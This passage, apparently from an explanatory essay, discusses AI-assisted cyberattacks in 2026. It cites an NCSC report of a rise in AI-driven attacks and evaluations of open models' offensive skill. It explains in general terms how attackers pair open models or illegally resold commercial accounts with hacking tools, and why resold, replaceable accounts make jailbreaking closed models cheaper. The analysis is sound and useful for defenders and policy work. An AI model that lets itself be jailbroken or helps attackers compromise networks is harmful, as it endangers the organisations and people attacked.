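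Open models improved quickly that year. By midyear, Lawfare described them as extremely useful for several kinds of cyberattack. It cited an independent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kimi 2.5 came out only about two months after Opus 4.5.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software, much of it designed for security testing, made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It did not exploit new kinds of weakness or give attackers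 abilities that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

That helps explain why open models were good enough. An attacker who only wants to try familiar weaknesses on thousands of poorly protected networks doesn't need the strongest model, so better safeguards on Fable 5 would do little to stop them. The NCSC did not publish how many attackers used open models, resold access or jailbreaks.

Resold access helps an attacker in a different way from an open model, by letting them hide behind someone else's account and replace it if the company closes it. The model's refusals and classifiers still apply, so the attacker may also need a jailbreak. Resale could even make jailbreaking easier, because losing an account after a failed attempt would matter less.

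The strongest models still have abilities that make them worth the effort of getting past their safeguards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. An attacker who wants abilities that no open model has yet must either get past a closed model's safeguards or wait for open models to catch up.
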